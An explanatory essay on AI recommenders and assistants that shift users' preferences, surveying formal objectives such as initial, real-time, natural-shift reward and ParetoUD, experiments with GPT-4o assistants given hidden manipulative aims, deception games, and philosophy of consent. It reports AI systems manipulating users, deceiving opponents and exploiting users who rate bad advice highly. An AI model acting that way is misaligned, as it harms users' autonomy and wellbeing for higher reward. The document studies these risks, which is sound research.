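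Under the penalty, people still choose items using their actual preferences. The recommender therefore gains if their tastes stay close to the baseline, because they then pick items that rank highly under the baseline preferences. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system optimized only to minimize the distance from initial preferences would actively try to keep people from changing. A path-specific recommender has no incentive to preserve people's preferences or to change them.

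However, its objective is harder to estimate. Suppose an article makes a reader visit the site more often and changes what she likes. To score the article, developers need to know how often she would click if she visited more but had the preferences she would have had without the article. No experiment can produce this combination directly. Farquhar and colleagues note that such effects are generally impossible to identify from experiments over more than one step, so developers must use a simulation or make further assumptions.

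The penalty method depends more on varied data. Carroll and colleagues trained and tested their network on 10,000 simulated records of ten steps each. About 40% of the slates matched those of the random recommender, so the network had plenty of evidence about what the researchers called natural shifts. A commercial platform would have little reason to show people so many random items.

Past recommendations often lack the variety needed to evaluate a new recommender. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a method, tested by YouTube, that reweights past data to estimate a new recommender's results. The old recommender must have had some chance of showing every video the new one might show, because reweighting can't recover outcomes that never occurred. A neural network will still predict those outcomes, but the platform has no data to check the predictions against.

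*KuaiRand* (2022) is a public dataset of randomly shown videos. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) used it to test recommenders trained with a user simulator. These recommenders were much better at predicting which videos people wanted, but this does not show that the simulator could predict changes in taste. To estimate natural shifts as Carroll and colleagues define them, a platform would have to give some people entirely random feeds for long enough for their preferences to change.

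Purchase data can also make stable preferences look as if they are changing. In Amazon reviews of electronics and clothing, *MEMOIR* (2026) found that the typical customer reviewed only new items in every period, and took this as a sign that preferences were changing. But someone who buys headphones after buying a laptop may have the same preferences as before. Penalising a recommender for such "drift" would make it less likely to suggest the headphones.

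### Evidence from real people and language models

There are no known tests of either method on real users or language models, even in papers from 2025 and 2026, but some recent experiments are relevant to particular steps.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can predict changes in people's beliefs. They had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with an assistant based on GPT-4o. In some conversations, the assistant had a hidden aim that was either harmful or beneficial to the user. Before and after the conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

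Language models then predicted how far each person's belief had moved. Their predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, accounting for roughly 9–25% of the variation. Some models consistently overestimated the shifts, and others underestimated them. A penalty based on such predictions would often apply to harmless conversations and miss influential ones.

Shen and colleagues found that scores from existing methods for detecting manipulation did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed, so penalising manipulative language would not solve the problem of induced preference shifts.

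Assistants also lack an obvious baseline equivalent to the random recommender, since random answers would be useless. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations in which an assistant could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users rated these conversations positively more often than usual, but the study had no data on how they would have rated other answers. To construct a baseline, developers would need that data and evidence of how the other answers would have changed people.

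A different approach is to help people resist the influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that labels manipulative messages, highlights the relevant wording and explains which hidden aim it might serve. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw the warnings shifted their beliefs towards that aim 78% less than those who did not.

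The effect is large, and the interface does not require retraining the assistant. But the experiment did not test whether similar warnings would make people distrust good advice, because no participant talked to an honest assistant. Smith and colleagues also gave the assistant its hidden aim themselves, whereas an assistant may acquire an incentive in training that even its developers do not know about.

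### When influence is useful or welcome

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a weak player can pretend to be strong to avoid an attack. Removing the reward for influencing the opponent made the player honest. However, limiting influence can also prevent a system from helping people.

In the other game, a player sees a hidden number and reports it to someone who must bet on it. The player is rewarded only through that bet, and it usually gains when the bet is correct but occasionally gains more by misleading the other person. With a path-specific objective, the player had no incentive to make any particular report, true or false, so it learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that the same objective would stop a system from learning to teach or persuade people.

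Shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and accepts only those that pass, was more successful. In both games, it produced the best honest policy. But the check covered every possible situation, which may not be feasible outside such small games, and it required a definition of deception. A similar check for preference shifts would require a definition of which shifts are unacceptable.

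A recommender might also need to influence people's preferences to protect them. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a platform that never recommends harmful content, although users who reject its suggestions can find such content elsewhere. The best recommendations are drastically different when the model allows users' preferences to change. If some recommendations would make people less interested in the harmful content, a path-specific objective that treated preferences as delicate would not count that benefit.

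Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to both methods because neither accounts for whether people welcome the change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a cooking site gave him a taste for them, a penalty on induced shifts could count this against the site, and a path-specific objective would give the site no incentive to change his taste. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't distinguish this change from manipulation, and that a recommender also has to learn people's meta-preferences.

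## Which preferences the system should serve

A penalty on induced shifts and a path-specific objective both give special weight to baseline preferences. Some people, like the researcher who wishes he liked mushrooms, would be glad to lose those preferences, so anyone who builds a value learner has to decide whether to rely on the judgement of the person as he is now, as he would have become on his own, or as the system could make him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers in the 2024 paper that introduced Bob's case and find a fault in every one. Philosophers have debated a similar question for decades, but mostly about people who choose their own changes.

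### Normative ambiguity

A policy is optimal with respect to a preference state θ if it maximises

E[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

A preference state θ is reachable if at least one policy has some chance of producing it. Judging a policy with respect to θ means using θ to score every step, even steps at which the person has other preferences. Carroll and colleagues call a decision process normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable preference state.

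Bob's case is ambiguous because never showing him conspiracy theories is best according to one of his preference states, and always showing them is best according to the other. But preference states can differ without creating ambiguity. In the earlier example of a person who opposes a change both before and after it happens, inaction is best according to both preference states.

The definition also doesn't account for how serious a disagreement is. A process can be ambiguous just because a change of taste would make someone prefer one good restaurant to another. Designers who find an ambiguity therefore know that they have a choice to make, but not how much it matters.

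### Why a richer state does not help

If designers add θ to the state, somebody still has to choose the reward for each step. When the system first shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he objects to it before the step and approves of it afterwards. The reward could be −100, by his preferences before the step (θₜ), or +100, by his preferences after it (θₜ₊₁). Always using θₜ gives real-time reward, but nothing in the model favours θₜ over θₜ₊₁.

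Storing the whole history in the state does not determine which preferences to serve either. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process with such a state can reproduce any rule U that scores a complete history, by giving a reward of 0 until the last step and then a reward of U. Because this works for every rule, it gives no reason to choose one over another.

### The same numbers in a different story

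The companion example has the same payoffs and transitions as Bob's case. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone. She does not want a nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants nudges, even for times when she would be tired again.

Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but to nudge Diana. If both judgements are right, no formula that uses only the payoffs and transitions can make the system do both. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that starts at random in one of the two situations. The system would act wrongly in one of them, whichever such formula its designers chose.

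A critic could reply that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people and express it as rewards. This practical objection leaves open whether a model with entries for truth or for meta-preferences could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's.

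The judgement about Diana is also less certain than the one about Bob. She may have good reason to rest, and overriding her could be paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues rate leaving Diana alone as roughly desirable and say that nudging her is hard to assess. By those ratings, a formula that recommended inaction in both cases would be tolerable, but it would never help people in Diana's position who would have been grateful for a nudge.

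### Eight objectives

In the table below, R_θ(t) is the value that preference state θ gives to step t, and each sum covers all H steps. P₀ is a probability under the policy of doing nothing, and θ* is a preference state that the designers pick. The columns on Bob are calculated over three steps from the payoffs given earlier. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, doing nothing returns him to his original preferences after one step. The last column is about a would-be poet, whose case is described after the table.

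| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob, if he starts out opposed | Bob, if he starts as a conspiracy theorist | The would-be poet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ(t) | Always show | Always show | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Σ R_θ_H(t) | Always show | Always show | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Σ R_θ₀(t) | Never show | Always show | Encourage him |
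| Natural-shift reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) R_θ(t) | Never show | Show once, then stop | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ(t), provided that θ develops as it would under inaction | Never show | Never show | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | R_θₜ(t) for the present step only | Never show | Always show | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | Σ R_θ*(t) | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
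| ParetoUD | No single sum: every reachable θ must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Never show | Never show | Leave him alone |

Real-time reward is based on the idea that the person living through a moment is the right judge of it. Final reward relies on hindsight, since people often come to understand their preferences better over time. Both ideas are reasonable if the system cannot change the person's preferences, but in Bob's case it can. Under final reward, showing him the theories over three steps earns 300, while leaving him alone earns 30.

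Most of the objectives also score a stretch of life by adding up the scores of its steps. A life that rises from misery to contentment then scores the same as one that falls from contentment to misery through equally good and bad moments. Carroll and colleagues cite philosophers who reject adding up moments this way, and others who think that the story of a life matters in its own right. A designer who agreed with them could use the construction above to score the whole history at once.

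### Preference lock-in

Initial reward scores every step by θ₀, the person's preferences at the start. This is appealing because a system should have no reason to change someone's preferences if the change cannot affect how it scores outcomes. Developers come close to this objective if they fit a reward model to a user's present preferences and then train an assistant to maximise that model's score over long simulated conversations.

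The objective protects Bob if he starts out opposed to conspiracy theories. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step, which keeps him as he is. If he changed his mind for some other reason, the objective would reward the system for changing it back. This is preference lock-in, where the system unnaturally keeps an individual's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues call it reward lock-in, adapting the term from discussions of "value lock-in", in which advanced AI fixes the values of a whole society.

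Periodically retraining the reward model may not free Bob from conspiracy theories, because he would keep asking for them. Similarly, if a user of a therapy chatbot at first endorses unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot may encourage those habits and keep him from questioning them later.

Lock-in can also involve trivial preferences. In the cooking game Overcooked, a human and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and scores 25 points when finished. Carroll and colleagues add a small bonus for work the human enjoys. She gets θ for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

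Suppose she starts at θ = 0, so she enjoys only delivering plates. Under initial reward, the robot has a reason to stop her from ever delivering an onion, even when delivering one would help the team. A single onion delivery would raise θ to 1/2, and she might then spend time on onions, which earns no bonus under her original preferences.

Under real-time reward, the robot has the opposite incentive. A soup can bring someone who loves onions a bonus of 3, but someone who loves plates a bonus of only 1, so the robot gains by blocking the plates until the person gives up and learns to enjoy onions. Carroll and colleagues derive these incentives by reasoning about the game and do not train a robot to test them.

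### The poet who hates being a poet

Even initial reward can give a system a reason to move people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to do so. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

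In the model, each step as a poet is worth −10 by the preferences he has as a poet. Suppose it is worth +10 by his original preferences, and a step without poetry is worth 0 by both. Over ten steps, initial reward gives 100 for encouraging him throughout and 0 for leaving him alone. Scored by the preferences he has at each step, constant encouragement is worth 10 for the first step and −10 for each of the other nine, a total of −80. The assistant has no incentive to make him dislike poetry as such, but it cannot help him live as the poet he originally wanted to be without changing his preferences.

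Optimizing for final reward leads to an even odder policy. The assistant encourages Derek for nine steps and then stops, because his ambition returns once the encouragement stops. Judged by the ambition he has at the end, the nine steps are worth 90, although he was unhappy for almost all of them.

Derek's case is less one-sided than Bob's, because his original ambition already allowed for unhappiness. Some people would admire an assistant that held him to it. Carroll and colleagues object that it seems wrong to keep someone constantly dissatisfied only to serve a goal he no longer has.

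Their other example of the same problem involves an everyday goal. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. This is an improvement from −1 to 0 by his initial preferences, but two units a day is worth −5 by his new ones, because he is anxious and still misses his target.

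A system could instead make a new plan at every step, using the person's current preferences and ignoring how they will change. Carroll and colleagues calculate that it would stop encouraging Derek once he disliked being a poet. But his ambition would then return, and the system would start encouraging him again, so he could go back and forth between the two lives indefinitely. Replanning would not free Bob from lock-in either, because as a conspiracy theorist he now wants more conspiracy theories.

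### Keeping to the natural course

Natural-shift reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time without the system. It allows people to outgrow their initial preferences, but only if they would have done so anyway. Even if designers could estimate this natural course perfectly, it might not be a good one. The system would still give conspiracy theories to someone who would have drifted into them on his own. The objective also gives the system no reason to help people develop in ways they would not have managed alone.

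Serving natural preferences also doesn't remove the incentive to influence. Without the assistant, Derek would keep his ambition and never act on it. His natural preferences are therefore the same as his initial ones, so the system again encourages him to become a poet. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system shows him one theory, because his natural preferences at the first step favour it. This delays his return to his original preferences by a step.

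Constrained real-time reward forbids such influence. The system may choose only policies under which θ develops exactly as it would under inaction, and among these it maximises real-time reward. In all five of Carroll and colleagues' worked examples, the system chooses inaction, if showing ordinary news counts as inaction in the clickbait example. A tutor could do little under this rule, because it could not change what its students believe or care about. Designers could relax the rule to allow small changes, but they would then have to decide which changes count as small.

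Myopic reward is meant to prevent influence by having the system optimize only for near-term reward. But some influence increases reward immediately, as clickbait shows. Derek's assistant also encourages him under this objective, because the first step towards poetry pleases the ambitious Derek and the objective doesn't count his later unhappiness.

### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to permit some influence without deciding which preferences are legitimate. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

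EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

Doing nothing always passes this test. The system therefore looks for a policy that passes and is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better according to some θ and at least as good according to every other θ. For Bob, only inaction passes, because showing him even one conspiracy theory in three steps lowers the total, judged by his original preferences, from 30 to −80.

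ParetoUD is more useful to Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher. The case is normatively ambiguous, but the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the system encourage either career. It does not need to assume that 10 points mean the same to Taylor the cook as to Taylor the teacher.

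This test does not settle which career to encourage. Carroll and colleagues allow an arbitrary choice and suggest that methods for dividing gains fairly between people might do better. An arbitrary choice lets whoever runs the system decide, even if it seems harmless in the example. A cookery school could pay the company to break the tie in its favour, and nobody would have grounds for complaint under the test.

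The main weakness that Carroll and colleagues identify is excessive caution. If a person's possible selves disagree strongly, inaction may be the only policy they all accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all. The approach also becomes more cautious as the system becomes more persuasive. Suppose an assistant that helps people stop smoking could also convince a smoker that doctors are lying about tobacco. Her preferences after being convinced are then a reachable preference state, in which she would reject the assistant's help. That rejection counts as a veto even if the assistant would never convince anyone of this.

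The test also misses some things that look like harm. It allows the AI to frighten Charlie about dehydration, because all his possible selves would rather he drank two units of water than one. The anxiety is part of having the new preferences, so it lowers a given self's score equally under both policies and doesn't affect the comparison. Carroll and colleagues say that ParetoUD guarantees "no harm to any 'self' by construction." Each self does approve of the extra water, but Charlie is more anxious than he would have been without the system.

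### Past commitments and present aims

Philosophers usually discuss changing preferences as a problem of prudence, or acting well for one's own good. Bricker's *Prudence* treats whether someone led a prudent life as an objective matter, judged by that person's own concept of the good. But people's values change throughout their lives, he adds, and their concepts of the good at different times may radically conflict. Finding a fair standard is already a problem when people change through ordinary living, and a value learner adds the difficulty that it can gain by changing the standard.

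Parfit discussed caring about one's life as a whole, without favouring any particular time. Carroll and colleagues say he rejected this as a practical possibility because people always evaluate from some point in time. They compare initial reward to the "present-aim theory" that Parfit discussed, in which present aims guide rational action and future aims get no special weight. An assistant that stores a person's present aims as a fixed goal cannot reconsider when they change, as the person could, and one that keeps updating them may follow aims that it has itself produced.

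Parfit's work on personal identity bears on how long an old preference should count. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he holds that identity over time consists in psychological and physical continuity, which is a matter of degree. If someone is only weakly connected to an earlier self, that self's commitments bind her less.

Alice's request that her assistant refuse any later demand for fast food is a commitment of this kind. If she had made it 30 years ago and had since become a very different person, it might deserve little weight. But the assistant soothed her over a far shorter time and left her memories and most of her character intact, so by Parfit's reasoning her request would keep most of its weight.

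Discounting old wishes as a person changes gives less protection against a system that changes people more deeply. The more the system weakened the links between Alice and her earlier self, who made the request, the less the request would bind it. Designers could remove this advantage by discounting old wishes only for changes that the system did not cause, but they would then need the unobserved natural baseline again.

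### Judging a life while living it

Sometimes every available choice leads to regret. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone deciding whether to marry. She will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. He argues that what she would feel about each life while leading it should count, not what she would have felt about a life she never led.

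Suppose a woman deciding whether to marry would rate marriage at 4 and single life at 6 if she married, but marriage at 5 and single life at 2 if she stayed single. Whichever life she chooses, she will prefer the other. On a simple reading of Bykvist's rule, she should compare the ratings she would give each life while living it, 4 for marriage and 2 for single life, and get married. This comparison assumes that she would use the same scale in both lives.

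Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* warns of a deeper problem. An account of well-being may be incoherent if preferences determine what is better for a person and desires determine what is good for her. Suppose she would dislike being married if she were married, and would like being single if she were single, but while single would still prefer marriage. Her desires within each life make marriage bad for her and single life good. Her preference while single makes marriage better for her, so something bad for her would be better for her than something good.

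The 2006 rule gives Derek sensible advice, since he would dislike being a poet once he became one. It gives the wrong answer about Bob, because he would rate each step with conspiracy theories at 100 while living as a conspiracy theorist, and each step without them at only 10 while living as he does now. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bykvist's approach trusts the judgements of future selves. That trust is often reasonable when someone makes her own choice about marriage, but it is harder to justify if a system selected the future self because that self gives high ratings.

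### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* starts from decisions such as whether to adopt a child or whether to emigrate. A person's current values might favour staying child-free, while the values they would have as a parent might favour adopting. Pettigrew proposes that the person treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values and, as Carroll and colleagues explain, choose by a weighted average of what those selves value.

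The weights can decide the matter, as Bob's case shows. Let w be the weight of his original preferences and 1 − w the weight of his preferences as a conspiracy theorist. At each step, showing him a theory is worth

−100w + 100(1 − w),

and doing nothing is worth

10w − 100(1 − w).

With equal weights, these come to 0 and −45, so the system shows him the theories. Inaction is better only if the original Bob has more than about 65% of the weight, and nothing in the averaging justifies giving him that much.

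The designers might instead give equal weight to how Bob's self at each step rates the whole history. If the system shows Bob a theory at each of three steps, one self rates the whole history at −300 and the other two rate it at 300. The average is 100, compared to 30 if the system leaves him alone. Real-time reward gives the same scores for the same reason, which is that the system can raise the average by creating more selves who agree with it.

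Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the preferences of a person's possible selves depends on who sets the weights and when. A person weighing her own possible selves does not usually gain by becoming someone whose preferences are easy to satisfy, but a system serving her might gain by changing her in that way. If the system learned the weights from her behaviour, it could change the weights too. Designers could fix the weights in advance, but that would also be a choice about which preferences deserve authority.

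Carroll and colleagues think the proposal makes real progress but raise two other difficulties. A person who sets new weights for each decision could end up with inconsistent plans, even if the weights are reasonable each time. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the values. Bob's low opinion of conspiracy theories may already include his view of how much his future self's enjoyment should count, in which case adding a weight would count that view twice. Some philosophers, including L. A. Paul, doubt that decisions that change the self can have any rational basis, because such decisions also change the basis for judging them.

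In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) asks when a government may "nudge" its citizens towards a choice, given that the nudge can change the values they later use to judge it. According to Carroll and colleagues, he suggests checking that people would approve both before and after the nudge. They describe the unambiguous desirability test as a generalisation of this idea to policies with many steps.

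### Idealised preferences

Under privileged reward, designers pick one preference state, θ*, and use it to score everything. If they pick well, the objective has no further problem, but to pick well they must already know which preferences the system should serve. A bad choice can also be self-defeating. If they pick Derek's ambition, for instance, the assistant makes him a poet, which moves him away from that ambition.

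One candidate for θ* is the preferences a person would have under better conditions. Carroll and colleagues discuss two versions. In ideal observer theory, which they trace to Roderick Firth's 1952 work, the right evaluation is the one an impartial observer who knew everything relevant would make. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Yudkowsky wrote about humanity as a whole, but the idea can also apply to one person.

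This approach can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because a better-informed Bob would presumably not want false theories, while a better-informed Diana might well want to exercise. It also seems safe from manipulation in principle, because what Bob would want under ideal conditions need not depend on what the system has done to him.

But nobody can observe those ideal preferences. They do not belong to any state that Bob could reach, so developers cannot ask him for them and would have to infer them from feedback that contains mistakes and passing moods. This requires a model of how people err, and Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that a program cannot in general learn people's biases from their behaviour. For example, a program that assumes an unskilled chess player is acting rationally may conclude that he is trying to lose.

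The system can also influence the estimate. If its designers rely on what Bob says after learning more, it could choose which facts he learns and in what order. If they ask what sort of person he wishes to be, it could change that wish first. Learning more may also change his preferences, as in Russell's durian example.

Some economists have suggested that preferences only appear to change. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that explanations based on changing tastes achieve very little. Carroll and colleagues quote later authors who say this could mean either that preferences really are stable or only that assuming stability makes theories work better. Only the first claim would give designers one true θ to serve, and until they found it, the preferences they measured would still appear to change.

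### Acceptable help without a theory of the best

Other objectives are possible besides these eight, and failures in a few small examples do not prove that no good objective exists. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless suspect that there may be no definitive account of what is optimal when preferences change, though they remain cautiously optimistic. People often help one another without a theory of changing selves, and others usually find the help acceptable. A good teacher changes what her students care about, and few of them think she should have resolved cases like that of Derek the poet first. Carroll and colleagues compare the problem to combining the preferences of different people, which societies manage to do despite proofs that no method is perfect.

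This is a good reason not to wait for a complete theory, but AI systems differ from human helpers in an important way. A teacher with a rough idea of what is good for her students does not usually search for cases where that idea is wrong, whereas training a system to maximise a score can amount to such a search. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, an assistant trained on simulated ratings found the 2% of users who would rate bad advice highly. A rule that is acceptable when people apply it with ordinary judgement may therefore be unsafe as a training objective.

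Carroll and colleagues expect designers to face a trade-off between limiting a system to unambiguously good help, which risks leaving it doing very little, and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. Such judgements are easier for narrow products. The designers of a fitness app can decide that Diana's view when she is energetic counts for more, and build only for that case. Whatever a social media feed shows influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and one rule is unlikely to suit all of these.

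Even this trade-off assumes that designers care only about users' welfare. Carroll and colleagues note that companies are under strong economic pressure to pursue other goals. A company that profits from engagement could defend real-time reward by saying that it respects what its users want now, even if its own system caused them to want it.

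## Whether consent to being changed can be trusted

Designers have no formula for choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences, but they may not need one if the person consents to being changed. Alice could agree to what her assistant does to her before the change (prior consent) or approve of it afterwards (subsequent consent), though the assistant may have influenced her answer in either case.

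Alice's case involves both kinds of consent. In her original request, she consented in advance to the assistant's refusals, although in Carroll and colleagues' account she later asks the assistant to disregard that request. Nobody asked her in advance about the soothing, so the only sign that she accepts it is her satisfaction at the end.

### What valid consent requires

Valid consent usually requires that the person have the relevant information, be competent to decide and be free from control by others. Carter (1974) similarly argues in *A justification of paternalism* that consent justifies interfering with someone for their own good unless the consent results from missing information, a logical error or a "warping" of the person's preferences.

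Alice relies on her assistant for much of what she knows about her diet, so it can leave her poorly informed. While soothing her, it may leave out the risks that would have made her object. Even an honest assistant could not tell her everything she needs to know, because nobody can yet predict very accurately how a conversation will change someone's beliefs.

Competence is harder to undermine, but a test of competence may not detect the problem. Phipps-Morgan (2012) explains in *Autonomy and Paternalism* that the philosopher Joel Feinberg treats competence as a threshold that depends on the task. Someone above the threshold may run her own life even if she does it badly, and cleverer people have no right to overrule her. Alice could stay above this threshold even if the assistant chose to ask for her agreement late in the evening, when she is tired and hungry.

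Soothing someone need not involve threats or lies, the usual examples of control. However, Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and understand how it works. If they are right, telling Alice that the assistant reassures its users to keep them satisfied would not be enough to free her from its control.

Consent also differs from satisfaction. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) describes consent as an attitude of not minding, in which a person gives up any claim to compensation. In one of his examples, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it. The owner can be glad of this and still demand payment for the wet bag. Similarly, Alice could enjoy her new routine and still resent the assistant for talking her out of the old one, so high ratings from her would not show that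 she consented.

Chwang adds that having no attitude toward a change differs from not minding it. People who never notice that a feed has changed them have therefore not consented to the change, however content they are.

### Alice's request as prior consent

Alice's request resembles Odysseus's order that his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore anything he says while he can hear the Sirens' song. Phipps-Morgan reports the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's view that Odysseus has preferences about his preferences, so the sailors respect his autonomy by ignoring his shouts. According to Chwang, Dworkin also suggested that consent can rule out later dissent if that is its explicit purpose. Alice's request has that purpose, because it covers every future request for unhealthy food.

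In Homer's story, the sailors who hold Odysseus to his original order have wax in their ears, and the song stops affecting him once the ship has passed. Alice relies on the assistant to hold her to her original request, but the assistant is also what is changing her mind, and it will keep doing so for as long as she uses it.

A rule that earlier consent always overrides later wishes would still be too strict. Chwang doubts that anyone may kill a mildly senile person who no longer wants euthanasia, even if she asked for it in advance and foresaw this situation. He also imagines a creature that loves its red hat but, during its only five minutes of unusual lucidity, decides that the hat is demeaning and forbids everyone to let it wear it again. Feinberg would follow whichever decision was more voluntary, and perhaps the earlier one if both were equally voluntary. Chwang has no firm intuition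 about such cases.

If Alice's health recovers, holding her to the request would serve little purpose. She could have allowed for this by asking the assistant to refuse until her doctor says her test results are normal. The assistant can change how she feels about her health much more easily than it can change a blood test result. Her request would then depend on a fact largely outside the assistant's influence, much like the goal in an uninfluenceable learning process.

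How much a person loses by being held to an earlier decision also matters. Chwang compares someone who has agreed to sell a collection of Beatles albums with someone who has agreed to have sex, and argues that the right to change one's mind deserves far more protection in the second case. Alice loses little if an assistant declines to order her a burger, since she can phone the restaurant herself. If the assistant could lock her kitchen, it would need much better grounds for ignoring what she now says.

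### Agreeing to an unfamiliar change

L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative: a person can't know what the experience is like until she has it, and it may also change what she cares about. Someone deciding whether to become a parent, for example, can't work out in advance how much she will value being one. If Paul is right, even a fully honest system might not be able to give people the information they need to consent to some changes.

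Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine beforehand. Even if they were, she argues, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what others say about the value of these experiences. She also considers the objection that parents' testimony may reflect how glad they are that their own children exist.

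What users say about an assistant may be unreliable for similar reasons. Those it has changed the most may be the most grateful, and those who disliked its influence may have stopped using it. A personalised system may also change each user differently, so Alice might not learn much from their experience about what would happen to her. If she finds their reviews through a feed, the feed also determines which ones she reads.

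Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask her permission before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content but not about how it will affect them.

A person can agree to each small change without agreeing to their combined effect. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, 50 recommendations raise a listener's liking for a jazz album from slight to nearly the maximum of 1, but no single recommendation raises it by more than about 0.04. If the service asked permission each time, she could reasonably agree 50 times without agreeing to become a jazz lover. The service would also have already changed her taste by the time she gave her later answers. Asking once about the whole change would avoid this problem, but the service would have to predict much further ahead.

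### Approval after the fact

Philosophers developed the idea of subsequent consent to justify paternalism. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin defines paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for their own good. As Chwang explains, Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict their children are betting that the children will later see that this was wise.

*Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) made consent the basis of a general theory of justified paternalism. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) restates Carter's conditions: the person may consent beforehand or afterwards, and a disposition to consent afterwards is enough if they would consent when asked or when given a relevant piece of information.

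In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and an official who has no time to warn him pulls him back. Chwang thinks the man's expected approval can justify this. If we judge the official by what he could reasonably expect, it doesn't matter that lightning might strike the man before he can approve. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that such a rescue doesn't need the man's approval. Even if the man condemns it afterwards, the official was right to act, provided that nobody knew the man would object, but it would be wrong to interfere again.

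Training an assistant on users' ratings also relies on predicted approval. But an assistant's answer can change the opinion its reader later uses to rate it, whereas pulling a man off a bridge does not change his opinion of drowning.

If a person's later approval were always enough to justify changing them, brainwashing would be justified whenever it made the person approve of it. Carter therefore excludes consent gained by warping someone's preferences. Chwang says the fault in brainwashing is that it bypasses the person's own reasoning. He points out that prior consent has the same weakness, since someone can be brainwashed into giving it. In his view, how the consent came about matters more than when the person gave it, but he does not work out which causes are acceptable.

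If the assistant soothes Alice by accurately telling her that one burger a month will do her little harm, she can weigh that fact. If it instead tells her that she deserves a treat whenever she feels anxious, it may change how she feels without giving her a reason. Training on her ratings rewards whichever approach pleases her more, so developers would need a separate way to keep the assistant from warping her preferences.

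Chwang's comparison holds in principle, but in practice a new user can give prior consent before the system has influenced her at all, while subsequent consent always comes after the influence.

### Why sincere approval can mislead

Approval can be misleading even when nobody has distorted it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines the common inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it". The inference often holds. If she works on her paper tonight instead of going to a film, she will be glad tomorrow because working is the better choice. But it fails for taking a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and feel happy about them.

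A harder case is a 14-year-old girl who is considering having a child. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad it exists, and Harman thinks this will be entirely reasonable. But Harman thinks the girl should wait, because her life would go much better. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad about that too, so the inference from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it" would support both choices.

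Asking which choice would make someone gladder does not solve the problem. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would make Mary and the other four considerably worse off. But she would be gladder to have had the child than to have decided against it, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence. A system that aimed for the strongest later approval would wrongly advise Mary to have the child.

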